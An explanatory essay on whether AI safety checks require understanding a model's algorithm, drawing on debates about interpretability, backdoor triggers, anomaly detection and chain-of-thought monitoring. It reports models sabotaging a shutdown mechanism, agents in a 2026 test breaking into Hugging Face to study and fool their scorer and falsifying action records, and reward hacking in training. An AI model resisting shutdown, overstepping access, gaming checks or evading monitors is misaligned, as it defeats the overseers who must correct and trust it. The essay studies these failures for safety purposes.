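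The philosopher John Zerilli doubts that human decisions set such a high standard. *Explaining machine learning decisions* points out that people explain even important official decisions by giving reasons rather than describing mechanisms. A judge, for example, might give a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful and she wants to rehabilitate him. Nobody asks what her neurons were doing or could understand the answer. Zerilli counts both humans and neural networks among the systems too complex to understand by inspecting their workings.

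Zerilli argues that an explanation is often good enough to judge whether a decision was justified if it resembles an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires and tracks the system's behaviour. People already predict a chess computer's moves this way, by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. He limits his argument to justifying decisions and accepts that some situations call for deeper explanations.

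I think this is a good answer to the demand that every explanation describe the model's calculations. But the second condition rules out many of the explanations Babic and Cohen dislike. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting failed this condition badly, since it suggested that CK had very good credit when the actual assessment was the opposite. A surrogate model fails the condition whenever its output differs from the network's.

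An explanation can meet both conditions and still hide discrimination, as the 62-year-old's letter does. Human decision-makers can give such explanations too, and an investigator can't make a loan officer forget an application and judge it again with a younger applicant. With a model, the investigator can change the age and rerun the application in seconds, which would expose the lost point without anyone needing to understand the algorithm. This test could miss a model that uses something associated with age, such as how long the applicant has had a bank account, unless the investigator thought to change that too. Somebody who could read the full scoring rule would see that factor listed.

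## Does a safety check before deployment require knowing the algorithm?

An investigator who suspects a bank of age discrimination can rerun old applications with the ages changed. The developer of a new AI system has no such record, because the system hasn't made its decisions yet. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Barnett thought theory simulatability mattered most for a safety check before deployment, which would look for what he called "bad cognitive policies".

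Filan argued for this view more fully in a 2020 forum post. He wanted developers to be able to inspect any AI system they had built and to keep it out of use if it was dangerous. He did not favour a particular method for building a safe system.

### Situations nobody can test

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers should find out whether a system might cause a catastrophe before it is in a position to cause one.
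2. They can't test it in every situation it will meet after deployment.
3. A system that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in some other situation.
4. So developers have to examine how the system works, as well as how it behaves.
5. Their examination has to cover arbitrary inputs, so they need what Filan calls mechanistic transparency.

Filan gave several reasons for the second step. The world is complicated, and nobody could simulate everything Amazon's chief executive might have to deal with. The system will also change the world it works in. It may create situations that never came up in training, and other people may learn from its predictions or look for ways to exploit it.

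Even without these problems, testing can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after a million tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. If people use the system a billion times, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of the real ones, which is false if the second step is correct.

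Filan's example for the third step uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody is known to have found. A system could contain a rule that makes it misbehave when its input contains two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. Checking this takes one multiplication. But the developers can't trigger the rule, however many tests they run, because they don't know the two numbers. The system might still receive the numbers years later, once somebody has found them.

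A person who could read the system's program would notice the rule without needing the two primes.

Nobody expects an AI system to use this exact trigger, but the example separates what a system does in tests from what it would do later. Developers also can't reproduce some more realistic triggers. They worry most about a situation in which the system really could escape their control, and they can't safely create one as a test. They could stage a fake version, but a capable system might notice the difference.

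### Testing harder, or growing slowly

Rohin Shah broadly agreed with Filan that more people should analyse neural networks. But he didn't believe this would prevent a catastrophe in the way Filan described, where developers understand a system, detect that it is dangerous and decide not to deploy it.

One of his suggestions was adversarial training, in which a second program looks for inputs that make the system fail, and the developers then train the system on them. If the second program is good enough at this, the developers have a strong argument that the system won't fail on any input in the range the program searched. Filan replied that such a program would need a good deal of information about the system's internals to find the inputs that matter. In the RSA example, even a program that could read the rule couldn't produce the input, because it couldn't find the two primes. But it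 could report the rule, which is all the developers need.

Filan also considered a more gradual approach, in which developers start with weak systems, watch how they behave, and stop to fix any problems before building stronger ones. He disagreed with it because somebody has to be the first to use a system of a given power, and its problems may be much worse than those of the system before it. For example, a system slightly more capable than all of humanity might be far more dangerous than one slightly less capable.

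In a separate discussion, Shah put more trust in ordinary engineering. He thought that if AI improves gradually, the usual engineering practices would probably work well, and that tools for inspecting models would be an obvious part of them. But he added the condition that the first failure must not be fatal. Ordinary engineering makes products very reliable, though not perfect, by learning from failures. So he and Filan disagreed partly about how sudden progress would be and how much harm the first bad failure would do, and interpretability research wouldn't settle either question.

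It also isn't always clear when deployment begins. Shah gave the example of OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 mostly in simulation, then played increasingly good human players, and finally played anyone on the internet who wanted a game. Filan answered that the check should come before a system controls anything it could use to cause a catastrophe, and that a screen with a person reading it might be enough. This affects the check itself, because many inspection methods run the network on chosen inputs. Filan was suspicious of such methods unless the developers could keep the network's outputs away from anything dangerous.

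The scheme also depends on what developers do with the result. Filan assumed that they would hold back a system that failed the check, since a catastrophe would be bad for them too. Wei Dai, who writes often on AI safety forums, feared that competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy increasingly capable systems even when safety work was too slow or too expensive to keep up. He accepted that interpretability could help people notice a problem, but objected to the optimism about using it to solve one. Shah agreed that noticing wouldn't be enough, and thought that society would then need to coordinate to stop deploying such systems.

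### Understanding a laptop

Shah's main objection was to the fifth step. He called mechanistic transparency "incredibly difficult to achieve" and compared a neural network to a laptop. People design laptops so that others can understand them, and teachers have put a lot of work into explaining them. Shah had years of training in computer science and still didn't think he understood a laptop at that level. He wrote that he would be shocked if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual gates.

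Filan replied that no single person needs to understand all the parts of a system, let alone all the neurons in them. He wanted the company's developers, as a group, to understand the intermediate parts and how they combine, with somebody understanding the neurons in each part. He thought companies already understood their laptops well enough by this standard. Shah didn't disagree and dropped the example, saying he had only meant to convey how hard the task is.

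This makes the safety check much less demanding than Barnett's test. The blank sheet was meant to test whether a person understood the algorithm, but a developer has no reason to work under that restriction. She can consult ten thousand pages of notes and ask colleagues for help.

A group that divides up the work of studying a system can miss a danger that lies in how the parts fit together. Suppose one part recognises exam questions, which helps the system format its answers, and another sets how closely the system follows instructions. The person studying each part could reasonably report that it is harmless. But if the first part controls the second, the system may follow instructions carefully only when its input looks like a test. To find this, someone has to know what both parts do and check the connection between them. The number of pairs to check grows much faster than the number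 of parts. With 100 parts there are 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 parts there are 499,500.

Another commenter pointed out that engineers understand laptops because they built them up over years from parts they already understood. Shah agreed that developers could do the same with neural networks, by training a small module, working out how it functions and using it to build larger ones. But he thought they would fall behind competitors who trained whole networks at once. Developers who trained a whole network at once would be more like engineers examining a laptop that had fallen out of the sky before anyone had built one. As a possible compromise, he suggested training a moderately capable network, studying its modules and reusing them in a more capable one.

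### How the cost grows

Shah estimated that training an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one such classifier. At $250,000 a year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

Filan then listed some corrections. Counting the researchers' time in the cost of training might reduce the ratio by a factor of two at most, as might counting the trial runs used to choose the training settings. Counting the cost of collecting the data might reduce it by a factor of ten. Even if all three applied in full, understanding the network would still cost 1,250 times as much as training it. He thought estimates based on this work were too high because the researchers had learned a lot about what to look for, which the next team could use.

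How the ratio changes as networks get bigger is more important. Shah thought that in the best case, where a network is made of neat modules, the work of understanding it would grow in proportion to its size. He expected the work to grow faster, because people would struggle to find the modules even where they existed. Checking would then take a growing share of the budget.

Filan answered with a rough calculation from a paper on how language models improve with scale. When computing cost C is the only limit, a model's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05. When the number of parameters N is the only limit, it falls in proportion to N^−0.08. If the two can be equated, which Filan said was "not at all obvious", then

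C^0.05 is proportional to N^0.08, so C is proportional to N^1.6

A network with 100 times as many parameters would therefore cost about 1,600 times as much to train. If the cost of understanding a network grew in proportion to its size, it would rise 100 times, and the ratio of understanding cost to training cost would fall by a factor of 16. If it grew with the square of the size, it would rise 10,000 times, and the ratio would increase about sixfold. Shah found the training estimate reasonable but doubted that understanding would become relatively cheaper. Neither of them had measured how the cost of understanding grows.

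### Would the account be readable?

The commenter in the chess discussion raised a different worry with Filan, which came from Wei Dai. If someone trained a human-level system only to be capable and then translated it into pseudocode, the result might have so many modules and interactions that no team could follow it. Wei Dai called this "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the "superintelligence" is the training process.

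Filan gave two reasons for hope. First, he thought developers might be able to steer training towards simpler networks, and that few people had yet tried. Second, he suspected that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, because mathematicians have already made progress on concepts like probability and utility. He admitted that studying with Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, might have biased him. He didn't claim that every intelligent system has this core, but he thought developers only have to understand the systems they build.

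Shah had suggested networks that do more than classify images would be harder to understand, especially when they outperform people. Filan disagreed because he thought planning was much more likely than image recognition to use crisp algorithms that people could write down as mathematics. The Sokoban network gives his view some support, since researchers later found a recognisable planning method in it. But the network is tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers explained only part of it.

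Chris Olah was more optimistic than either of them. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), he thought that with enough effort people could turn a neural network back into code that humans can understand, even if the code was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, and he confirmed that this summary, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub), was accurate. He expected very simple models to be easy to understand, somewhat larger ones to be confusing because they lacked the capacity for clear concepts, and still larger ones to become clearer again. He expected this trend to reverse at around human level, as models began to use concepts that were precise but alien to people.

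Filan later reviewed this account and wasn't convinced. He thought better image classifiers only seemed to have more human concepts, since nobody yet understood how the networks built them. Even if a network does use simple concepts, people may not be able to find them. Neuroscientists struggle to recover human concepts from the wiring of a brain, even though other people understand many of those concepts easily. Olah's team had by then published work on the inside of an image classifier, but it involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand, which Filan did not expect to scale. Filan had argued that a safety check needs mechanistic transparency, but he thought the public evidence at the time of this review hadn't yet shown it to be achievable.

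### Where the account is wrong

Any account that people can read will leave something out. Shah compared this to programming, where a person can write every line of a program and presumably understand all of it, and the program will still have bugs. Each layer of abstraction between people and the neurons adds another chance to miss something.

Filan suggested training each module to match the developers' description of it more closely. He hoped that if developers did this separately for each module, the remaining errors would be unrelated, so they would make the system work less well without causing a catastrophe. Shah replied that developers could use a description that good in place of the module, provided it ran fast enough. He guessed this wouldn't work well, because there may be no descriptions without leaks.

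In a comment on evhub's post, Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, proposed that a readable version of a network should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. This standard allows researchers to round off weights and delete any that don't affect accuracy, but it is far stricter than the 85–90% fidelity of Wu and colleagues' trees. Goh said that his team had no interest in mere approximations.

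But this check would miss the RSA rule. No test input triggers the rule, so deleting it doesn't change accuracy, and the readable version could meet Goh's standard without it. The developers would read this version, find nothing wrong and deploy the original, which still contained the rule. They would be safer deploying the readable version, as Shah's remark suggests. Otherwise, they need evidence that their account is complete, which good performance on ordinary inputs can't provide.

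Barnett argued that the errors in cases where a surrogate tree and its network disagree were probably neutral. Similarly, engineers design bridges without quantum mechanics, even though their simpler physics is slightly less accurate, because they don't expect anything to exploit the difference.

The numbers depend heavily on whether a network's harmful decisions are related to the errors in an account of it. Suppose the account is wrong about 10% of the network's decisions. If the harmful decisions are unrelated to the errors, the account will be right about roughly nine in ten of them, and someone who studies it carefully should find the harmful policy. If the network has learned to do harm only where the account is wrong, they will find nothing. One day after making the comparison with bridges, Barnett published a post that one of its readers thought argued the opposite. He explained that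 he had since thought of circumstances in which a model could be expected to work against the people inspecting it.

Olah's proposal has the same limit. He thought interpretability tools would let developers discover that a system had learned the wrong thing, throw it out and train another. But according to Hubinger, this works only as long as the system isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Hubinger believed that if developers have to take an arbitrary model and work out whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". He wanted them to design the training so that deceptive models would be unlikely to arise.

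### Knowing the algorithm may not be enough

Even if developers had a complete and accurate account of the algorithm, they would still have to recognise what is dangerous in it. Deception is unlikely to have its own clearly identifiable module. For example, a routine that predicts how a person will react to a message is useful for teaching, selling and lying, so developers would have to know how the rest of the system uses its predictions.

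Filan therefore wanted research on transparency to be accompanied by a theory of what to look for. The theory would include what he called structural definitions, which define terms such as "agent", "belief" and "preference" by facts about a system that developers can easily check before running it. By contrast, under one common definition, a system is an agent if people can't usefully predict it by studying its mechanism but can by assuming that it pursues a goal. Whether a system meets that definition depends partly on who is making the prediction, and they have to run the system to check their prediction, which may be too late.

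He compared this with temperature. Physicists can define temperature through energy and entropy, but anyone can measure it with a thermometer, and the two methods agree for almost any system. Filan hoped for a similar tool for detecting dangerous goals. He conceded that nobody had yet given a satisfactory account of "optimisation" or "belief" in terms of computation, and that some of these terms might have no good definition.

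Also, for mathematical reasons, knowing a procedure doesn't always reveal whether it will ever give a particular output. A developer could understand every step of the puzzle-checking network from an earlier section and still have no practical way to find out whether it will ever output 1. If an output of 1 meant "disable the safety controls", the developer wouldn't know whether the network was safe.

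So a developer who knows the full algorithm may still be unable to tell whether the system is safe. But if the developer sees that the system has a rule for disabling the safety controls, they can refuse to deploy it without first finding out which inputs would trigger the rule.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Olah's team had a way to measure their progress without fully explaining a network. In what they called the auditing game, one researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another then has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that people who could reliably win this game could also catch flaws that nobody had planted.

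Anthropic later ran a similar exercise on a language model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes how a "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find out what was wrong with it. More than one succeeded, and some of those teams used interpretability tools productively. Amodei presents this as practical experience and says that the methods still need to scale.

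The blue teams can't have needed the model's whole algorithm, because nobody had it. Amodei writes in the same essay that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions. The teams were looking for one fault, and clues to a fault can turn up in a model's behaviour or in a handful of its features.

The exercise was also easier than a real check in some ways. The red team had planted a problem in the model, so a blue team that found nothing knew it had missed something. In a real check, a team that finds nothing doesn't know whether it has failed or the model is safe. A flaw that arises naturally in training may also be harder to spot than a planted one, especially if the model has learned to hide it.

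How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the audit would catch a flaw if there was one. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that the audit would catch it three times out of four. The audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, then

chance of a flaw = (0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) = 2.7%

This is a big improvement on 10%, and the developers achieved it without knowing the algorithm. But if the audit would catch that kind of flaw only one time in five, the chance of a flaw falls only to 8.2%. Audit exercises measure how often auditors catch planted flaws. To use that rate for a real system, developers have to assume that its flaws are about as easy to find as the planted ones.

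### A brain scan

Amodei's long-term goal is a test that he compares to a brain scan. It would be very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan the model, try to fix any problems with further training, and scan it again. He expects such tests to become a key part of how companies check their most capable models before deploying them.

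Amodei's reason for looking inside a model is close to Filan's. He argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well when that served its aims. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be of some use but shouldn't be trusted very far.

But Amodei asks for much less than Filan does. A doctor can find a tumour in a scan without knowing how the brain produces thoughts. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027, which allows for missing some. Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years, but worried that AI would become extremely powerful before then.

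Coverage is the main weakness of this approach. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the list covered 3% at most. The scan would be more useful than that if the listed features are the most common and important ones, which they may well be. But a rarely used trigger is the sort of feature most likely to be missing. Developers also have no large collection of models known to be dangerous, whereas doctors know from millions of patients what a tumour looks like.

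He opposed legally requiring companies to carry out such scans, at least for the time being, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred to make them disclose how they test their models, including any use of interpretability. A law could not have required mechanistic transparency at that point either, because no company could have complied. In 2020 Shah had raised the idea of a law against building systems that use more than a certain amount of computing power unless they are mechanistically transparent, and thought research could make such a law less costly. Filan replied that if this transparency barely worked or was extremely expensive, the law would look worse than other ways of restricting powerful AI.

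### Letting a computer read the network

All these proposals depend on a person eventually understanding something about the system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a method that might not. Its researchers want a program that estimates, from the model's structure, how often the model will cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

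Knowing a program's structure can help a safety check measure risks too rare to observe in testing. Suppose a program tosses 100 fair coins and does something harmful if at least 96 come up heads. The chance is about 3 in 10^24. Even if someone ran the program a billion times a second, the harm would occur about once every ten million years on average. But anyone who can read the rule can calculate the chance in a few minutes by counting the ways to get 96 or more heads and dividing by 2^100.

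The hope is that a computer could make the same sort of calculation for a network that no human understands. ARC conjectures that for any network architecture, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. The researchers say the methods they have found often do far better than sampling. These results are still a long way from a safety check, because they are for networks with random weights, which are very different from networks trained to do something in particular.

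If developers train a model until the estimate is low, the training may find weights that make the estimate wrong instead of weights that make the model safe, so ARC wants an estimator that is adversarially robust. The estimate also depends on which inputs the model will receive. For the RSA rule, it would be practically zero if the inputs were ordinary text, but very different if they included a news report that somebody had found the factors. People could use the method without understanding the network, but they would still have to make assumptions about the future that Filan thought they couldn't make reliably.

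Filan would accept a computer's help with the inspection if it relied on algorithms that people already trust. He would accept the use of another machine learning system only if developers had first made that system transparent and verified it too. Otherwise, they would have the same problem with the inspecting system.

### Waiting for the unusual input

The commenter who asked Filan about the chess players wasn't persuaded that a safety check requires knowing the algorithm. Their main concern was an AI system that deceives people. They suspected the most likely cause would be an input unlike anything in training that made the system act strangely. Methods that explain single decisions could detect this when it happened. A mathematical description of the entire system would probably be long and complicated, and developers would have to do a lot of work to figure out from it how the system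 could come to deceive people.

The commenter accepted most of Filan's argument, including that the dangerous input may be one developers never thought of, but saw this as a reason to study the input when it comes. Developers could then concentrate on the situation the system was in instead of trying to understand what it would do in every possible one.

Checking the system while it is in use does mean giving up the first step. Filan wanted the check to come earlier so that the system could not do harm before anyone noticed. If the system received the factors of RSA-2048, somebody would have to run the explanation, understand it and intervene before the system finished acting on its rule.

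## What can explanations of single decisions do for safety?

Barnett considered decision explanations less important provided that people knew their systems weren't running bad cognitive policies. Nobody knows this about any leading AI model. Until somebody does, people still have to find out why a system did harm and stop a running system that is about to do harm, and both tasks start from a particular action.

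### Why the motive matters

Suppose an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, deletes a company's backups. It may have mistaken them for temporary files. Or an employee may have told it to free up disk space without mentioning the backups. Or it may have learned in training that freeing up space earns a high score, and deleted the backups despite having good reason to think the company wanted them. The company could prevent the first mistake by labelling its files, and the second by rewording the instruction. Neither fix is likely to help much in the third case, where the developer has to change what training rewards.

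The agent's motive here means whatever consideration led to the act, whether or not the agent feels anything. The agent could run the same commands in all three cases, so investigators need other evidence. They can read what the model wrote before it acted and run it again with something changed.

### Why models resisted being shut down

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. It may have had something like a survival drive, or it may have had conflicting instructions, since the user had asked it to finish the problems and hadn't made clear whether the shutdown mattered more.

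In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested these two explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, mostly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first read what Gemini wrote just after the shutdown message. Whenever it failed to comply despite an earlier warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress, which suggested that conflicting instructions caused the resistance. If so, removing the conflict should end the resistance. A survival drive should instead produce more resistance when the threat is greater.

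They ran Gemini 1,000 times in each version of the experiment.

| What Gemini was up against | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus news that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but a shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

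OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

The 7% makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. To comply, it had to ask for the next problem immediately, so a run in which it tried to submit its answers early counted as resistance. The third version changed two things at once, and some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from the second change, an instruction to keep asking for problems. That instruction was added because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

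The last version is better evidence against a survival drive. A system that wanted to survive would have as much reason to resist after finishing its work as before, and Gemini never resisted after finishing. But it may not have believed the threat was real. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply after an advance warning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. If it also took the threat of being wiped as part of a puzzle, its compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real threat.

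Palisade had less success with clearer instructions. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, increasingly firm wordings reduced resistance by OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wordings in their own setup and found that these worked less well than their own. Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. The strength and clarity of the instruction mattered there too, and models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. So wording clearly has a large effect, but the perfect scores may depend on the particular wording and setup.

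A commenter on the Google DeepMind post thought that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. Being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to work out that avoiding it is useful. On this view, Gemini worked that out but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that a narrower motive was enough to explain the results: the model avoids a shutdown because it would interrupt the task it has just been given. The commenter answered that this was exactly the kind of reasoning that worried them. By then the two more or less agreed on why Gemini had done it, but they disagreed about what more capable models would do in other situations. More runs with these maths problems could not settle that disagreement.

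### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. In some tasks the flaw can't be used for this, so the agent had no honest way to pass.

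Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI's technical report the following month also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents instead seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program that would score them.

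Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

These records showed that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal one. A worked solution might still have helped, but many of them were already confident that their task had none. They held back from submitting the flag because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face and hoped to learn from them how the scorer did this, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and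 an agent could have handed in its flag and passed. Nobody could have inferred this motive from the break-in alone, because it depended on a mistaken belief that appears only in the agents' reasoning and messages.

METR also had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Asked for one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, and notes that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want the records in order to study the scorer. The counts favour METR's reading, but OpenAI's remains plausible.

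The difference affects the repair. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. That would do nothing about agents that wanted to fool the scorer. Either way, they were trying to pass a test that they couldn't pass honestly, and OpenAI has evidence for this which doesn't depend on the agents' reasoning. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the rates per task gives

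(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Taking the impossible tasks out of the test makes sense on both accounts.

Unlike Gemini, the agents seem to have understood what the user wanted. METR found that they often wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that using the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, could cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of their earlier rate. Instructions to stay within bounds may therefore have been enough to stop these agents, even though knowing that an act was forbidden evidently wasn't.

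The agents can't have been motivated only by their own scores either. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Many of these agents believed they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which models use an official tool to work together.

METR's conclusion relies mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each and were far too long for three people to read. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the break-in. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique.

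The more serious gap is that METR couldn't rerun the main model, which powered the other 95% or so, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda got a hypothesis from Gemini's reasoning and then tested it by changing the prompt, but METR couldn't test its own. A simple test would be to tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right, most of them should then hand in the flag and leave Hugging Face alone.

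OpenAI's researchers could look further back, at the model's training. They reviewed the reasoning from past runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the main model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. The agent found a way to read the hidden original, copied it exactly and earned a reward. This is the same fault as in the third version of the deleted backups, and developers can learn from an explanation of this one decision which exercise to repair.

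### Reading the reasoning as it happens

The investigators read all this weeks after the break-in, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning while the agent works has a chance to stop it. Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, so the explanation exists before the decision takes effect. METR had already used simple monitoring of this kind to find cases where models cheated in its tests. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as possibly promising for detecting reasoning about complex harmful actions.

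The word "complex" matters because a model can add two small numbers without writing anything down, so its account of the method may be wrong, as Haiku's was when it claimed to have carried the 1. A plan with dozens of steps is harder to carry out without writing. The model uses the text as notes, and somebody who reads them will probably see the plan.

Training can make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. If developers reward a model for finishing its tasks and penalise it whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model that scores best is one that cheats without mentioning it. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. That may be why agents that worked hard to falsify the record of their actions showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, though METR isn't sure.

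Even honest reasoning is hard to monitor when harm is rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of ten million actions, it will flag 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real, and the people who review the alarms will be tempted to stop checking them.

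An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd network activity, which staff traced to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run that were using their own message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The main break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, although the agents had been stating their intentions explicitly the whole time.

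OpenAI now plans to monitor its models' reasoning more widely. It also offers an automatic reviewer in Codex, a second model that checks risky actions before they run and can block them. The July agents worked without it. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on a sample of those agents' transcripts, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These results are preliminary and come from an incident OpenAI already knew about.

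A monitor that reads one agent at a time could still miss a plan that is spread across hundreds. A quarter of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave an assignment from another agent as one of their reasons for joining. Part of the explanation for such an agent's decision is in another agent's transcript, and METR had to trace messages from their writers to their readers to reconstruct what happened.

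### Flagging a decision by how the system reached it

A system might also reach a harmful decision without writing anything that reveals it. ARC hopes to estimate the risk of catastrophe from a network's structure. It has a related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, for monitoring a system in use, which ARC researcher Mark Xu explained to Filan in a 2023 interview.

Ordinary anomaly detection works on products. A factory that can't define a bad widget can still measure its widgets and throw out any that are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual reasoning inside the system instead of unusual output. It would work roughly like this:

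1. Collect a large set of cases in which the system behaved well.
2. Find an account of why it behaved well in those cases. A computer has to be able to use this account, but no human has to be able to read it.
3. For each new input, check whether the same account still explains what the system is doing.
4. If it doesn't, take the system offline and retrain it.

Filan gave the example of a system that behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. If its training covers only the first 40 days, it will pass every test. But any explanation of its good behavior has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always comes out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation fails and the monitor raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the system was about to do. The RSA rule from the previous section should set off the same alarm, since the system's input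 would never have contained the two factors before.

New inputs don't have to trigger an alarm. A system that has learned to add will get larger numbers than it saw in training, but if it adds them by the same method, the explanation of how it adds still holds. But harmless facts can also be constant in training. A system trained entirely before 2024 will eventually see the date 2024 for the first time, and a monitor may not be able to tell this from day 50.

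Xu thought that false alarms were manageable as long as new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. Suppose a check has come out the same way in n trusted cases. If the next case is the first exception, it is one odd case among n + 1, and any of them was equally likely to be the odd one. So the chance of this is at most 1/(n + 1). With m separate checks,

chance of a false alarm ≤ m / (n + 1)

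For 10,000 checks and a million trusted cases, that is 1%. With 30 million checks, one for each feature in the largest substitute model for Haiku, a million cases would give no guarantee.

In use, the inputs don't all come from the same source. Filan imagined an AI system that runs an army and has to deal with a mutiny for the first time. It would need to think about new things, and its owners wouldn't want the monitor to shut it down for that. They could describe its usual reasoning more abstractly, so that handling a mutiny fits the description. But then "behave well until you can take over" might fit it too. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". Nobody in the interview claimed to have a working method, and choosing the right level of detail is as much a problem here as it was for deciding whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two.

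### The next input

Each of these methods can be used only once the system has acted, or at least started to act. Filan wanted to avoid that risk by checking the system before deployment.

An explanation also covers only the act it explains. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and they think it perfectly plausible that resistance would return if the experiment were modified. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could explain why hundreds of agents attacked one company over three days in July, but they had no way to tell what the same model would do with a task that had no scorer to fool.
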